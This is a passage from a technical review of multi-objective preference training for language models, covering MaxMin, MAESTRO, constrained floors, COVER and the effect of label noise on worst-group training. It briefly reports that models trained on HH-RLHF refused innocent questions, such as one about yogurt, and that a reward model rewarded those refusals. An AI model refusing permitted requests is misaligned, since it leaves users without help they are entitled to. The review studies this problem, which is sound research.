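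An experiment with GPT-2 is closer to a mixture of behaviours. Four fifths of the preferences favoured positive film reviews and one fifth favoured short ones. With a single reward, the model learned to write positive reviews but not short ones, while with MaxMin it learned to do both. Length is one of the easiest features for a reward model to detect, so this result shows that a model can fail to learn even an easy behaviour when only a small share of the data favours it.

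Chakraborty and colleagues' clustering would not find subtle behaviours in an ordinary dataset, because it groups people, and the same person may label pairs about refusals, hedges and maths. Grouping the pairs instead would require a way to tell which behaviour each pair teaches.

### Searching for the worst-served trade-off

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, October 2026) applies the worst-case idea to models that users can steer. Users state a trade-off in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and training has to cover the whole range of trade-offs. Earlier methods sample training trade-offs from a fixed distribution, so the model may get little training on the hard ones.

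Lee and colleagues prove a short lemma about this. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the trade-offs is hard, and compare two models. One scores $\Delta$ higher than the other on the easy trade-offs and $\Delta$ lower on the hard ones. Its advantage on average is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\Delta-\varepsilon\Delta=(1-2\varepsilon)\Delta,$$

which is positive whenever the hard region is less than half of the total. If the hard tenth loses one point and the rest gains one, the average rises by 0.8. Provided the hard trade-offs were already the worst served, the lowest score falls by a full point.

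The same arithmetic applies to behaviours in a preference dataset, if $\varepsilon$ is a behaviour's share of the pairs. The lemma shows that an average can favour a model that neglects a behaviour. It doesn't show that training will find such a model, or that the neglected behaviours will be the subtle ones.

Their method, MAESTRO, pairs the model with an adversary, which is a probability distribution over trade-offs. In each round, the adversary gives more weight to trade-offs on which the model scores badly, and the model then trains on trade-offs drawn from the updated distribution. Using a distribution instead of the single worst trade-off keeps the training target from changing abruptly.

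They trained Llama-2-7B with five random seeds and compared it with four other methods. The scores below combine the rewards in the proportions the user requested, first for the worst-served trade-off and then averaged over all the trade-offs tested:

| | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful | Good summary and faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst trade-off: MAESTRO | 0.76 | 1.08 | −0.28 |
| Worst trade-off: best other method | 0.41 | 0.67 | −0.18 |
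| Average: MAESTRO | 1.32 | 1.51 | 0.60 |
| Average: best other method | 1.12 | 1.23 | 0.67 |

On the two conversational tasks, MAESTRO improved the worst case more than it improved the average. The competing methods differ from MAESTRO in many ways, so a better test of its adversary is to keep the rest of the training the same and use a fixed distribution. Compared with three fixed distributions, the adversary helped modestly on the harmlessness and helpfulness task and considerably more on the humour and helpfulness task.

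Faithfulness (adding nothing that the original text does not state) is the subtlest quality in the table, and MAESTRO did not score best on it. Lee and colleagues explain that the two summarisation rewards hardly conflict, so an adversary has little to exploit. A subtle behaviour that is slow to learn but conflicts with nothing might gain just as little from MAESTRO.

A higher worst-case score can also reflect a flaw in the reward. When users asked mainly for harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, regardless of the training method. The training reward model scored those refusals highly, but a separate reward model penalised them. Giving such a reward more weight would make the refusals more common.

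### Minimum levels

Constrained methods let a developer set a floor for each behaviour. In Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a method called MOPO maximises one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows several weighted objectives alongside the constrained ones. With a main objective $J_1$ and a floor $b_k$ for each other objective, the problem is

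$$\max_\pi\ J_1(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_k(\pi)\ge b_k .$$

A common way to maximise $J_1$ while keeping each other objective $J_k$ above a floor $b_k$ is to maximise $J_1+\sum_k\lambda_k(J_k-b_k)$. The weight $\lambda_k$ rises while objective $k$ is below its floor and falls towards zero once it is above. Unlike in worst-group training, a behaviour stops getting extra weight once it is good enough, and important behaviours can have higher floors. If a floor cannot be reached, its weight keeps growing. Agnihotri notes that such methods often satisfy constraints poorly or oscillate.

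The floor has to apply to the right measurement. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, the mean helpfulness margin doubled while helpfulness accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so a floor on the mean margin would have missed the drop in accuracy.

Adaptive weights don't reliably protect the harder objective. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared nine ways of combining these rewards, including one with adaptive multipliers like $\lambda_k$. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight of the nine methods improved conciseness and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B, however, most of the same methods improved all three qualities.

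Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance between each reward and the weight that training gives an answer. Like the correlation discussed earlier for GRPO, this indicates whether the next update is likely to improve that reward. When the covariance falls below a target, COVER raises the reward's weight, and otherwise it leaves the weights alone. The table compares COVER with fixed weights, on maths and on MBPP, a set of programming problems:

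| | Fixed weights | COVER |
|---|---|---|
| Maths: final accuracy | 35.8% | 43.5% |
| Maths: fall from peak accuracy, in points | 14.9 | 10.1 |
| Programming: fall from peak pass rate, in points | 14.1 | 9.0 |

These gains are in the neglected objective itself, so they are stronger evidence than a higher combined score would be. COVER reduced the neglect but didn't remove it, as it still left maths accuracy ten points below its peak. On GSM8K, where all the objectives improved anyway, COVER ended at most 0.02 below fixed weights on any of them. Lu and Jiang measured correctness, which a program can check, but a reward for calibrated confidence would be harder to build.

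### Recording why an answer won

All of these methods work better if the data show which behaviour each pair trains. Zhou and colleagues propose recording the reasons for each preference and representing objectives such as truthfulness, privacy and safety separately. They also want training to distinguish preferences that a model may trade off from requirements it must meet, so a helpful answer, for example, should not make up for a privacy violation. They argue for this design but do not test whether recording reasons improves training.

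For the composer pair, an annotator might record "expresses justified uncertainty". A developer could then count the pairs that teach calibrated confidence, check their labels, weight them as a group and hold some back for testing. UltraFeedback's separate ratings for honesty and helpfulness already provide some of this information, but averaging the ratings discards it.

Recording the reason for each choice helps a developer find pairs in which the more accurate answer is also longer, and balance them with pairs in which it is shorter. The recorded reason alone does not change what the model learns, since a reward model can still predict the choice from length. Annotators may also give a respectable reason for a choice they made because one answer looked more thorough.

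### Reasons to leave a weak group alone

The group with the highest loss may simply have the worst labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in image classification in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. In Waterbirds, one of their datasets, most land birds and water birds appear against a matching background. Group DRO is meant to protect the exceptions, such as a water bird on land. But earlier studies they cite suggest that many methods of this kind can do much worse when training labels are wrong, even when they are given each example's group. Jo and colleagues also found that a method designed to cope with wrong labels did substantially worse when the errors were concentrated in the small groups.

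Bird photographs differ greatly from chat data, but the same mechanism applies, because mislabelled examples tend to have high losses and worst-group training gives more weight to groups with high losses. Selective DPO discards many of the pairs that worst-group training would emphasise, and two of the three hardest pairs that Gao and colleagues printed looked mislabelled.

Noise in one group's labels can also limit how well the model learns another group. Suppose a quarter of the confidence labels are wrong and all the refusal labels are right. The average loss on the confidence pairs then cannot go below 0.56 unless the model memorises the errors. Refusal reaches the same loss at a margin of only 0.28, and improving refusals past that point does not improve the worst-group objective. A fairer target would be the gap between each group's loss and the loss of a model trained on that group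 alone. Instead of using loss, Jo and colleagues weight training examples by their similarity to a small validation set with clean labels.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) separates pairs with reversed labels from pairs that carry no information about preference, such as two equally good answers. Reversing the label helps with the first kind, but no label or weight can make the second useful. For pairs with close ratings, MixDPO trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, which at least avoids training on an arbitrary contrast.

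Even with perfect labels, a developer may want to prioritise the clear behaviour. A model that answers a request for bomb-making instructions can do more harm than one that sounds too sure about a composer's birthday. In the idealised example, learning both behaviours at equal speed cuts refusal's margin at $t=1$ from 2.66 to 0.75, which is too large a loss if refusals are not yet reliable. Setting a minimum weight for refusals and giving the rest to calibrated confidence fits that priority better than equalising the two behaviours. The same reasoning does not justify prioritising verbosity or flattery, which can be just as easy to learn.

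### Tracking each behaviour during training

A developer can't choose sensible weights or floors from an average score, because gains on some benchmarks can cancel out losses on others. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, DPO on code pairs alone moved a Llama model's average over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 50.2. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 57.9 to 70.7, while its score on the science questions in ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1.

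The developer needs a held-out set with carefully checked labels for each behaviour, and results from several points during training. About 400 pairs per behaviour give a sampling error of roughly two percentage points in accuracy. Reward margins alone are not enough, so the results should include ranking accuracy and samples of the model's writing.

The curves are easiest to interpret next to those from a separate run on that behaviour's pairs alone. If confidence in the mixed run trails the separate run but catches up before training stops, the behaviour needs no extra weight. If confidence levels off lower than in the separate run, more weight may help, provided the separate run shows that the pairs can teach the behaviour. If confidence falls below the starting model's, the developer should check for a conflict with another behaviour or for displacement before raising any weights.

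The tests also have to catch overcorrection. They need to include harmless requests alongside dangerous ones, to reveal a model that refuses too much. A test of calibrated confidence needs familiar questions, such as the capital of France, as well as obscure ones, because a model that hedged about everything would do well on the obscure questions alone.
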